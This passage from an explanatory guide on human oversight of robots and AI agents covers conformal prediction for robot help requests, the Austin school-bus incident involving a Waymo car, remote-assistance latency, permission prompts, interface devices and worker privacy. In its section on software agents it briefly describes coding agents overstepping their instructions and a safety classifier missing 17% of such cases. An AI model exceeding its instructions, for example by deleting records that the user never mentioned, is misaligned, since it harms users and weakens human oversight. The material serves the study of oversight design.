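The scores need not be accurate, because the next step is to calibrate them. People label the right option in a set of sample scenes. For each scene, the method calculates 1 minus the score that the model gave to the right option, so a large number means that the model did badly. With N scenes and a target success rate of 1 − ε, it sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

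⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call that value q. In a new scene, the method keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the delivery company has 19 labelled scenes and wants 90% success. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest of the 19 values. In other words, the threshold is the second-lowest score that the model gave to a right option. If the lowest two were 0.12 and 0.20, the threshold is 0.20. Robot 7 now meets two different obstructions:

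| Option | Score at the van | Score at the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Go round by Church Street | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Go round on the road | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pass on the pavement | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Something else | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At the van, two options score at least 0.20, so the robot asks the operator to choose between waiting and Church Street. At the bin, only one option does, so the robot continues along the pavement without asking. If the company wanted 95% success, the threshold would fall to 0.12, and the question about the van would also include going on the road. This would make the question longer but less likely to leave out the right answer.

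The basic guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of sample scenes, so the success rate with any one set may be lower. To reuse a single set, Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenes and made the threshold stricter, so the chosen success rate would hold with 99% confidence. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. For multi-step tasks, they used the lowest score that any correct step received, which extends the guarantee to the whole sequence.

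In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences. With a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of 50 trials and asked for help on 58% of steps. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their scores reached a set total, succeeded about as often but asked for help on 72% of steps. Without help, the arm succeeded 38% of the time.

In a second experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the right action. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can execute it. It also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, so a robot that never detected the metal bowl can't ask whether to keep it out of the microwave.

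The kitchen robot asked for help on 67% of tasks, which would overwhelm one person supervising a fleet. Ren and colleagues deliberately filled their tests with ambiguous instructions, so a robot on ordinary streets should ask much less often. A poor language model also takes up more of the operator's time. When the researchers replaced the original model with GPT-3.5, which favoured some letters over others, the method still reached its target but asked for help 86% of the time.

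Even when the guarantee holds, mistakes can be concentrated in the most dangerous situations. Suppose 5% of a robot's scenes are road crossings and its list leaves out the right option at every one. The robot can still meet a 90% target if it does well enough elsewhere. A designer can calibrate crossings separately. But conformal prediction counts every failure equally, whether it leads to a late meal or a collision, so the designer should also make the robot ask permission for the most dangerous actions, even when only one option remains.

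The sample scenes must also resemble the ones the robot will meet, so a threshold set in July may fail on the first icy morning. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) adjust the threshold during use, even though a person supplies the right answer only occasionally. When the person's preferred behaviour changed, their robot arm asked for more help and learned the new behaviour sooner than with earlier methods. Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2025) address the gap in perception in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*. They estimate uncertainty about what the robot sees separately from uncertainty about what it should do, and have the robot look again when the first is high. A robot with a muddy lens could then clean the lens or change its angle before asking for help.

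Both changes still assume that the operator answers correctly. If the right option is on the list in 90% of scenes, the robot asks in 60% of scenes, and the operator chooses wrongly in 5% of those, the success rate could fall to 87%. Even that small a drop may be unacceptable if one of the wrong answers concerns a school bus.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report of 3 March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School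 Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

The car did well at first by the standards of the last few pages. It stopped, was unsure about something that warranted doubt, and asked. But the answer it received made it less safe than no answer would have.

Waymo's recall the month before had a different cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus and then set off too early because their software had calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo corrected that software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The January car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer, which a better rule for getting out of a bus's way couldn't prevent.

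The NTSB report doesn't explain why the assistant said no. The question may have contributed, because it combines two questions, so "no" could mean either that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. The traffic may also have misled the assistant. Three vehicles passed in the lane between the bus and the Waymo car after it stopped, and might have briefly hidden the stop arms. A fourth passed in the lane beside the Waymo car before the assistant replied. Someone who saw that traffic moving could reasonably, though wrongly, have thought the bus was parked.

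Two later developments suggest that the problem was wider than one assistant. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the investigators added a 25 March incident to the same inquiry. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished updating its cars.

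Waymo told Reuters that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but citations undercount incidents. The first known event in the recall report produced no citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The NTSB has not announced a probable cause for the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 at the earliest.

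### A safer exchange about the bus

The published sequence of events already shows several points where the exchange could have stopped the error, so a designer needn't wait for the probable cause. The car could have shown the assistant two questions, "Is this a school bus?" and "Are its lights flashing or its stop arms out?", beside a few seconds of video. Video is better than a still image because a flashing light is dark half the time and a passing van can hide a stop arm. The display should mark where the car has detected the arms, so the assistant can check that spot instead of searching the whole scene.

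The acknowledgement could then have included the consequence: "You answered: signals off. Car will now pass the bus." This would have given an assistant who had misread the question a chance to notice, but one who had misjudged the picture would probably have confirmed the mistake. The acknowledgement is therefore not enough when children may be crossing.

The car also needs to weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose its sensors give a 90% chance that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is

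(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

The assistant's answers are much more reliable than the average answer to a hard question, but if the car goes, there is still about a one-in-six chance that it will be passing a loading bus. If passing one is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should wait whenever that chance is above about 1%. So it should stay where it is and reply with a challenge, such as "Sensors show a stop arm out. Please look again."

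A second assistant who also answered "No" would lower the chance to 0.4% if the two made their mistakes independently. Their mistakes wouldn't be independent if both saw the same obstructed picture, or if the second could see the first one's answer. The second assistant should therefore see fresh video and no previous reply. Often it is easier to wait, because the bus will retract its arms within a minute or so and the question will no longer matter.

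This check should apply only to the dangerous answer, a "No" that contradicts the sensors. A single "Yes" is enough to keep the car stopped. The check would add little work on a normal morning, but it might take minutes during a backlog like San Francisco's. The car has to keep waiting during that time, which is another reason for it to ask only from a place where it can safely wait.

All seven companies told the Senate inquiry that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites Austin as a reason to doubt this, which seems fair on the known facts. The companies' examples mostly concern movement, which may point to a gap. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. A check for obstacles would catch that danger, but in Austin the lane past the school bus may well have been clear. The answer the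 car received there was wrong about a fact that determined which rule applied, so a car needs to check the facts its assistants give it as well as the paths they suggest.

### What the Senate inquiry found about delay

The Senate report also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the Austin assistant outdated information. The companies' figures for one-way delay vary widely. Waymo gives medians of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility's delay is usually 100–140 milliseconds but can reach 500, and Zoox's can reach 333. Nuro reports 200. Motional's link takes 300 milliseconds from car to assistant and 80 the other way. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

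These delays matter most while the vehicle is moving. At 30 mph, a car covers 6.7 metres in half a second, the round-trip time for an assistant abroad at Waymo's median delay. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. In Austin, the car was standing still and the assistant was in Michigan, so a typical delay is unlikely to explain what happened.

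The operator usually adds far more delay than the network. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", including the time to read the question and respond. Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce legislation on delay, reporting, and remote assistants' locations and qualifications. A useful reporting rule would cover the full time to an answer, because a limit on network delay alone would miss most of the time in which a scene can change.

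It would also cover how often people help, which every company refused to disclose. May Mobility objected that companies don't measure this in a standard way, so the figures could mislead. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of the car's performance, since most requests resolve themselves. Both concerns about measurement have some merit, and a standard definition that counted only answered requests would address them. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but the total number of interactions could have risen over that period.

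The missing number matters because even excellent assistants make mistakes. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week. If assistants got one answer in a thousand wrong, they would give 40 wrong answers a week at one question for every ten rides, but only one every two and a half weeks at one question for every thousand rides. An outsider can't tell which rate is closer to the truth, or how many of those answers concern anything as serious as a school bus.

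### Questions and approvals for software agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval for an action.

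When people interrupted, 32% of the time they were supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 5% of the time they had changed their requirements. This is some of the best evidence that reports alone aren't enough, because it comes from real work rather than a designer's example. However, it doesn't show whether the interruptions improved the result, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons.

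Agents also fail to ask questions they should ask. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, removed details from programming tasks and let agents question a simulated user. Asking improved performance by up to 74% over working from the incomplete instructions alone. But the models were bad at telling which instructions were incomplete, so the benefit depended on prompting them to ask. Similarly, a delivery robot that never recognizes its instructions as ambiguous won't ask about them, whatever threshold its designer has chosen.

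Permission prompts have a worse record than questions. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of them. This rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. If three of every 100 requests were harmful, a user who refused seven could have caught all three or none. But such a high rate is consistent with the approval fatigue described earlier.

Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each of an agent's steps to watching it and stepping in. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and stepping in suits a programmer who follows one agent closely and can undo its edits. It would suit the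 operator of 20 robots less well, because by the time the operator noticed a bad crossing, the robot would already be in the road.

Approving a plan is a middle course between approving every action and approving none. A programmer might let an agent replace a payment library, edit files in one folder and run the tests, as long as it asks before accessing the customer database. One decision covers dozens of small actions, and the next prompt means the agent has reached a limit the programmer chose. Anthropic found that about 0.8% of the agent actions it examined on its public API appeared irreversible. If a system asked only about those, people would see around eight prompts per thousand actions and might read them.

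Software can screen the remaining actions, but not perfectly. Claude Code's auto mode uses a separate model to block risky actions, and in a small test on real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the model missed 17%. A person therefore still needs to approve irreversible actions, and the approval prompt should state what will change, which instruction seems to permit it and what can't be undone. For example, "Delete 4,212 customer records; your request mentioned only test accounts" shows the programmer a reason to refuse.

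## Choose interface devices, and weigh worn sensors against implants

The operator has to look at permission prompts, routes on a map, lists of blocked robots and the camera picture of a robot crossing a road. If robot 12 reports a flooded street during the crossing, the operator has to look away from the camera picture to read the report. The console could instead speak the message or signal it through a vibrating belt, and the operator could answer by voice or gesture. Such devices are non-invasive interfaces, which carry messages or sense the operator without surgery. The invasive alternative is an implant with electrodes that a surgeon places in the brain.

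### Why a sound may disturb less than a line of text

According to multiple resource theory, people have several partly separate pools of mental capacity, and two tasks interfere less when they draw on different pools. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), separates the pools along four dimensions:

- **Stage:** perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action
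- **Code:** spatial or verbal material
- **Sense:** sight or hearing
- **Type of vision:** focal vision, for reading and recognising things, or ambient vision, for sensing movement and orientation across the whole visual field

Wickens also gives a simple score for how much two tasks interfere. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The designer then adds 1 point for each dimension on which both tasks use the same pool, so the total runs from 0 to 8.

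Suppose watching robot 7 cross the road is difficult and understanding a short message is easy, and together these tasks score 3 points for demand. A text message adds 3 points because it competes with the camera picture for perception, sight and focal vision, bringing the total to 6. A spoken message competes only for perception, so it adds 1 point, bringing the total to 4. These scores rank the options, but they can't show whether the operator will cope with either one.

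In a driving simulator, people drove on three kinds of road while doing a second task presented in three ways. A slightly modified version of the score accounted for 98% of the variation across the nine combinations in how much the second task disturbed responses to hazards, although nine averages are few to fit. It predicted lane keeping poorly. Drivers prioritized lane keeping over other tasks, and they could do it with ambient vision, which that version of the score left out.

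The pools are less separate than the score implies. In *Auditory Stimulus Detection Partially Depends on Visuospatial Attentional Resources*, Wahn, Murali and colleagues (2017) found that detecting sounds draws partly on the attention people use to follow objects by eye. In *The Impact of Task Demands on Fixation-Related Brain Potentials during Guided Search*, a demanding listening task reduced the brain's processing of what people saw. A long spoken explanation may therefore interfere with the crossing even if the operator never looks away.

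Sound can also attract too much attention. Wickens describes "auditory preemption", in which a sound pulls people away from a task that matters more. A voice announcing a late meal might do this. Changing the medium doesn't remove the need to decide whether a message should interrupt. The choice of medium matters most when the operator is overloaded, because someone with capacity to spare can usually handle a message in any form.

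### Vibrating belts, vests and gloves

Wickens left open how touch fits into the theory, but experiments generally support using vibration. Prewett, Elliott and colleagues (2012) combined 45 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* and found that adding vibration to a task or to existing visual cues improved performance. In *Tactile Displays for Soldier Systems*, Elliott, Mortimer and Skinner (2019) describe a review of 64 studies with similar results. Touch was particularly useful for alerts, directions and other spatial information.

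Elliott and colleagues also report a trial with 31 soldiers. One soldier made hand signals in a glove containing motion sensors, and another felt a matching pattern from a vest with 20 vibrating motors. The soldiers detected every signal from the vest, but they detected fewer ordinary hand signals and took longer to notice them. On the obstacle course, however, the person signalling walked behind them, so they could easily miss a hand signal. The trial is good evidence for touch when people are looking elsewhere, as soldiers on patrol usually are, but weaker evidence for touch when someone already faces a screen.

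A more recent experiment did involve screens. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car or drone as up to three other vehicles closed in on it. A vibration on the vest indicated where each one was coming from. People rated their own situation awareness afterwards with SART:

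| Average SART score | Screen only | Vest only | Screen and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Wang and colleagues found no reliable change in workload between the three interfaces, but their study had less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed. The awareness scores are also hard to attribute to touch. The simulator gave the vest the direction of each approaching vehicle, while people with only the screen had to work it out from four camera views, so an arrow on the screen might have helped just as much.

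In pilot tests, vibrations that swept across the body worked for one hazard but confused people when there were several, so the researchers switched to a vibration at a single point for each hazard. People still needed 8 to 10 minutes of practice before the main experiment.

A vibrating vest would help the operator of 20 delivery robots less than it would help a person monitoring one car. With one vehicle, a vibration on the left can mean "something is coming from the left", but with 20 it doesn't show which robot is involved. A short buzz at the wrist for urgent alerts, with the details on the map, would avoid that problem. Adding a tone might also help, since *Auditory–tactile presentation accelerates target detection in a multitasking situation* found that sound and vibration together made people faster at detecting targets while they did other tasks.

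Touch feedback is also useful when an operator controls a robot's hand directly. In *A Wearable Pneumatic Device for Continuous, Closed-Loop, Bidirectional Tactile Interaction* (2026), 19 people gripped more gently in all three tasks when they could feel contact at their fingertips, and worked more efficiently in two of them. The results were less clear in *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (Graves, Kong and colleagues, 2026), where 16 pairs of people used two humanoid robots to lift and turn over a crate. When a robot's finger touched the crate, the operator felt a buzz on the same finger, heard a note, or both.

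All 32 operators ranked video with vibration above video with sound, but neither vibration nor sound detectably reduced completion time, failures or workload compared with video alone. The experiment could reliably detect only a difference in completion time of about 45% or more, so vibration may have helped somewhat.

### Speech, screens and augmented reality

Speech suits short messages that need immediate attention. At an ordinary 150 words a minute, a 15-word forecast takes 6 seconds to hear, and nearly 4 to read at the rate assumed earlier. The operator can't skim a spoken forecast or look back to check the time it gave, and two robots can't usefully speak at once.

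Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared speech with a screen while separately varying how much information each gave. Their 25 participants used a joystick to move a robot arm that also steered itself, an arrangement called shared autonomy. The software estimated which object the person wanted and combined the two movements:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the person's command, u_r is the software's, and u is what the arm does. The weight α rises from 0 towards 1 as the software becomes more confident. If α is 0.7 and the software has picked the wrong object, 70% of the weight goes to a movement the person doesn't want. The person feels the arm pulling away but may not know why.

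In some trials, participants received no feedback about the software's estimate. In the others, they received either the most likely object alone or several candidates with confidence scores, on a tablet or by voice. Each person tried every version while putting groceries on shelves and while sorting recycling from a more cluttered table.

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time the software identified the right object and reduced how often it changed its estimate. The four did not differ reliably on either measure, though 25 people are too few to rule out modest differences. Showing the inferred goal seems to matter more than the medium or the extra detail.

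People's preferences were much less even. For the shelves, 13 of the 25 preferred the screen with every candidate and its score. For the cluttered table, 12 preferred the screen with a single box around the most likely object, and only four preferred the one with all the scores. Nobody preferred the detailed spoken version in the first task, and only two people did in the second. Trust rose reliably only when the screen showed the single box in the sorting task.

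The delivery operator doesn't steer continuously, so these results transfer best to moments when the system has to infer what the operator wants. If the operator says "keep them off the bridge", the system should highlight its chosen bridge on the map, but it needn't read out the probabilities of three others.

Augmented reality, which draws information over a person's view of the real world, has less direct evidence. Belsare and colleagues note that earlier shared-autonomy studies tested such displays as part of a particular control system, which makes the display's own effect hard to isolate. Augmented reality would clearly help a technician standing beside a stranded robot, who could see its intended path on the pavement. The fleet operator, who is across town, can see the same path drawn on the camera picture without wearing a headset.

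### Answering by voice, gesture, gaze or muscle signals

Multiple resource theory also applies to replies. An operator steering a robot by hand can say "robot 12, wait" without letting go of the controls. Speech is a worse choice during a phone call or in a room full of other operators. "Seven" also sounds a lot like "eleven", so the readback described in the last section should show which robot the command will affect.

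Gaze is a fast way to point. An eye tracker can select the robot the operator is looking at, so the operator doesn't have to find the right dot with the mouse. But people constantly look at things without wanting to act on them, which human-computer interaction researchers call the Midas touch problem. A simple remedy is to select with the eyes and confirm with a key. The tracker could also show that the operator has never looked at an alert, but it can't confirm that an alert has registered, since programmers' gaze did not reliably predict whether they would catch a defect.

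A camera or a sensor glove can recognise gestures, but a newer method measures the electrical activity of muscles through the skin of the wrist. It is called surface electromyography, or sEMG. Kaifosh and Reardon (2025), in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, tested a wristband with people who had no meaningful experience of using one for the task. The software needed no calibration to the individual. These are the median results:

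| Task | Wristband | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Move a cursor to a target | 1.51 seconds | 0.68 seconds with a laptop trackpad |
| Complete a pinch, tap or swipe command | 0.88 a second | 1.45 a second with a game controller |
| Write text by moving the hand as if holding a pen | 20.9 words a minute | 25.1 when handwriting without a pen or decoder; 36 on a phone keyboard |

The wristband did worse in every comparison, but it needs neither a surface nor a handheld device. Meta now sells a version, the Neural Band, that vibrates to confirm each gesture. A wristband might suit a staff member walking beside a robot and carrying its parcel, but an operator at a desk already has faster devices.

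Kaifosh and Reardon's wristband registered the expected command 89–95% of the time, depending on the gesture. Some errors were the wearer's rather than the wristband's, but the robot would respond the same way to both. At 93%, about one command in 14 goes wrong. That error rate is tolerable for scrolling a map but far too high for "stop", which should have a physical button.

Typing without a keyboard is less reliable still. *Typing Reinvented* (2025) decoded typing from muscle signals, getting about 20% of characters wrong for new users, or 10% after adapting to the individual. *From Muscle to Text with MyoText* (2026) reduced the error rate to 5.4% on recorded data, partly by using a language model to reconstruct sentences. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 15-character command such as "Close Mill Lane" would be error-free 43% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, which would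 leave more commands intact, but a language model may turn an unfamiliar street name into a more common one.

### Estimating workload and attention from the body

All these replies require the operator to do something. Passive sensing instead estimates the operator's state from signals they produce anyway, so that the console might hold back a message or offer help. Each signal is an indirect measure:

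| Signal | What the device measures | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil width | Widening that often accompanies mental effort | Pupils also respond to the brightness of the screen |
| Heart rate | The speed of the heartbeat and variation between beats | Stairs, coffee and illness affect it too |
| EEG (electroencephalography) | Small voltages on the scalp from many brain cells active together | Blinks and jaw movements produce voltages of their own |
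| fNIRS (functional near-infrared spectroscopy) | Changes in blood oxygen, from the near-infrared light that returns through the scalp | Blood flow lags brain activity by seconds, and the light reaches only the brain's outer layer |

To estimate workload from a signal, researchers first record people in situations labelled as low or high workload. They cut each recording into short stretches and calculate features of each, such as average pupil width. A model then learns which combinations of features go with which label. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) combines bodily signals with behaviour. This makes sense because a fast heartbeat is more informative when the operator has also started missing messages.

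The labels limit what the model can learn. Researchers know when they made a task harder, but they can't directly observe whether it overloaded a particular person. If they use people's ratings as labels instead, the model learns to reproduce those ratings, including any mistakes.

An fNIRS experiment shows how hard the signals can be to interpret. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), 38 students worked in pairs, each with a software agent, to place police resources on a map using past crime data. When the agent gave no explanations, activity rose in a frontal brain region associated with mental effort, but the students' ratings of mental demand did not change reliably. The sensor may have detected effort that the students didn't notice, but the same region has also been linked to suspicion and to controlling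 negative emotions.

Eloy and colleagues then compared the 15 seconds before a student moved one of the agent's markers with similar periods in which the student left a marker alone. Under some conditions, another frontal region was more active before a rejection. They conclude that predicting trust from these signals is feasible, but their comparison shows only a difference between averages. They did not train a model and test it on new decisions.

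Earlier work that they cite did test one, classifying whether people were suspicious with an average accuracy of 76%. It used leave-one-participant-out testing, in which researchers train the model on everyone except one person and then test it on that person. This is the right test for a device meant to work on new operators, but the study used a laboratory task, so the result doesn't show how the model would perform over an eight-hour shift in which the operator talks, eats lunch and moves the headband.

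The wristband gives some idea of how much data a sensor might need to work reliably on new people. Kaifosh and Reardon first trained a separate gesture model for each of 100 people. For 98% of them, their own model worked better than any model trained on someone else. General models became accurate only with recordings from hundreds or thousands of people, up to 6,527 for handwriting. Pinches are also much easier to label than mental overload, so studies with a few dozen students are unlikely to produce a workload sensor that works for everyone.

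When overload is rare, most overload warnings are false, as the earlier example showed. If estimates are 76% accurate and arrive every 15 seconds, and the operator is overloaded a tenth of the time, the console would get about 52 false alarms an hour.

The consequences depend on how the console uses the estimate. If it moved robots to a colleague automatically, as software moved jobs in the Army aviator experiment, each false alarm could leave two people unsure who was responsible for robot 7. A false alarm that made the console hold back an alert could be worse. If the detector missed an overload, the operator would be no worse off than without it, unless a manager had cut staff because of it. The safest use is an offer the operator can ignore, such as "Pass robots 14 to 18 to Sam?"

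The console can already count the open requests and measure how long the oldest has waited, without a sensor on the body. There is little reason to install a pupil camera unless it predicts missed alerts better than those two numbers.

### How much information a brain signal carries

Brain-computer interfaces use signals from the brain as deliberate commands. Researchers often compare them by bit rate, which accounts for the number of choices, the accuracy and the speed. The usual formula for the information in one selection is:

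B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of choices, P is the chance that the system selects the intended one, and B is in bits. The first term is the information in a perfect selection. The other two subtract the information lost to errors.

Suppose an EEG headset lets the operator choose between "wait", "go round", "turn back" and "call me", and gets 90% of selections right. An error-free choice among four options carries 2 bits. Errors at this rate subtract 0.63 bits, which leaves about 1.37. At 20 selections a minute, the headset carries about 27 bits a minute. If accuracy drops to 70%, each selection carries only 0.64 bits, and at 25%, which is the same as guessing, it carries none.

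Speech carries roughly 39 bits a second, or 2,340 a minute, about 85 times as much as the headset. The comparison is rough because researchers use a different method to estimate the information in speech. The formula also assumes that all four choices are equally likely, that the system recognises each equally well, and that its errors are spread evenly across the other three. It leaves out how much harm an error does, so confusing "wait" with "go round" counts the same as confusing "turn back" with "call me".

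EEG spelling systems do much better than this example. Kaifosh and Reardon give 100–300 bits a minute for them, compared with 528 for their own handwriting wristband. Muscle signals are stronger and easier to separate than signals that have passed through the skull. But the wristband needs working nerves and muscles, so it may be no use to someone with severe paralysis.

### What implants can do

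There is a strong case for implants for people who cannot speak or move. An electrode inside the brain records much cleaner signals than one on the scalp. Kaifosh and Reardon, who promote a rival technology, acknowledge that implants have turned brain signals into language at rates comparable with ordinary computer input.

Neuralink had implanted its device in 21 people by late January 2026. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which compiles the company's figures, reports that several participants controlled a cursor at 8–10 bits a second, the average range for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The implant can restore a paralysed person's use of a computer, and one participant has used a robotic arm to eat.

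Restoring speech is harder. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink trained its system for Kenneth Shock, who has the motor neuron disease ALS. Shock first spoke sentences aloud, then mouthed them, and finally imagined saying them. The software converted activity in the brain areas that control speech muscles into speech sounds and then into words, and a computer spoke the words in a copy of Shock's voice. Neuralink acknowledged that speed and accuracy still needed to improve.

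In September 2026, another company, Paradromics, announced that the first user of its Connexus implant could answer open-ended questions in real time. She has a motor neuron disease that makes her speech hard for most people to understand, and she used the system to talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company quotes two sentences that the system decoded without error. They show that free conversation is possible, but examples chosen by the company can't establish an error rate.

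By late October, a participant in Neuralink's speech trial could also give tasks to Grok, an AI agent, by imagining the words. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes this as a prototype tested with one person, and notes that Neuralink had not published detailed figures for its speed, accuracy or reliability. Even a slow, imperfect version could be valuable to someone who cannot type or speak.

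The risks are harder to justify for a healthy worker. Implantation is brain surgery, and the threads of Neuralink's first implant partly pulled back from the brain. The company says its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and it has recorded no serious adverse events related to the device. These results are encouraging, but 21 people are too few to reveal uncommon harms. No health authority, including the US Food and Drug Administration, has approved the implant for general use.

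### Would a faster link help people keep up with AI?

Neuralink presents the Grok demonstration as an early sign of what a faster brain-machine connection could allow, according to Tesla Mag. The broader argument is that AI agents are becoming much faster while people still communicate at the speed of speech and typing. A person who can't explain a goal quickly may leave out details or stop correcting the agent. A faster connection would let people convey more of what they want and so keep more control.

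This argument has some force for long, complicated instructions, but supervising a fleet requires much less output from the operator. If people approve 93% of requests, the rate Anthropic found for its coding agent, an average yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.37 bits, because most answers are predictable. Sending it at 8 bits a second would take about a twentieth of a second, so the operator spends nearly all the time deciding how to answer.

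The effect on fleet size is correspondingly small. If the operator spends 2 of the 30 seconds per request entering the answer, and an implant eliminates those 2 seconds, one person could serve 15 robots instead of 14 at the 70% limit on utilisation. Halving the time it takes to understand the problem would help far more, and a clearer camera picture or a better-worded request might achieve that.

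The implants in these trials also carry information only from the brain to the computer, so the robot's report still has to reach the operator through the eyes, ears or skin. Future implants might send information into the brain, but the operator would still have to work out what a blocked pavement means for three deliveries. Mitchell and colleagues complained that software agents produce plans faster than people can meaningfully review them, and a faster way to send approvals could make that problem worse.

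An able-bodied operator can get most of the available speed without surgery. The wristband's 528 bits a minute (8.8 a second) is within the range Neuralink reports for cursor control, although the two figures come from different tasks. An ordinary mouse is in that range too. A company can give non-invasive devices to a whole workforce and replace them when better ones appear, and anyone who dislikes a device can take it off. Implants still need decoders tailored to each person, and their signals change over time.

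This could change if implants became safe and routine, and if trials showed that they helped people understand a system or correct it sooner. A higher bit rate alone wouldn't show that. The comparison is already different for a paralysed operator, because an implant might make the job possible.

### Privacy and consent at work

A device that takes measurements from the body can reveal more than the employer needs to know. Pulse measurements used to estimate workload may also suggest illness, and a pupil camera could record how alert each operator was at four in the morning. Muscle signals differ so much between people that removing the name from a recording may not make it anonymous.

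Consent is a weak protection here because an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. European data protection law requires consent to be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can usually give it freely to an employer. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover physical states such as fatigue, so a detector that warns a tired operator is easier to defend than one that estimates whether the operator distrusts the company's software. A designer of the second kind needs legal advice before building it.

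Suppose a fleet company wants a pupil camera only to decide when to offer help. The console can process the images itself, keep the latest estimate for a minute, then delete it. The operator should be able to see the estimate and switch the camera off, with no record going to the manager. If the company keeps the estimates for a year, somebody will eventually want to use them in a performance review. Operators who expect that have good reason to avoid the camera, and their efforts to look alert would make its estimates less accurate.

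Devices that take deliberate input also have to separate commands from everything else. Neuralink's speech system used to need a physical button to start and stop decoding, but the new version detects the intention to speak by itself, which is a great help to someone who is losing the ability to press a button. Paradromics reports distinct patterns for attempted and imagined speech, which might help a system ignore private thoughts but could also make some of them readable. Workers who can press a button should keep one for starting and stopping decoding.

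A worn device also makes it simpler to leave the job. An operator can return a wristband on the last day, while an implant would need either another surgery to remove it or someone to maintain it after the employer stopped paying.

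## Test the exchange before relying on it

A console that looks well designed can still lead its operator to approve a route into a flooded underpass, so the fleet company needs to test the operator, the console and the robots together before it relies on them.

Nuclear regulators offer a precedent. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out a method and review criteria for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In a keynote paper (OECD-NEA, 2021), O'Hara describes such validation as performance-based tests of whether hardware, software and staff together meet the plant's requirements. The NRC also expects plants to keep monitoring human performance after launch.

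### What the operator has to get right

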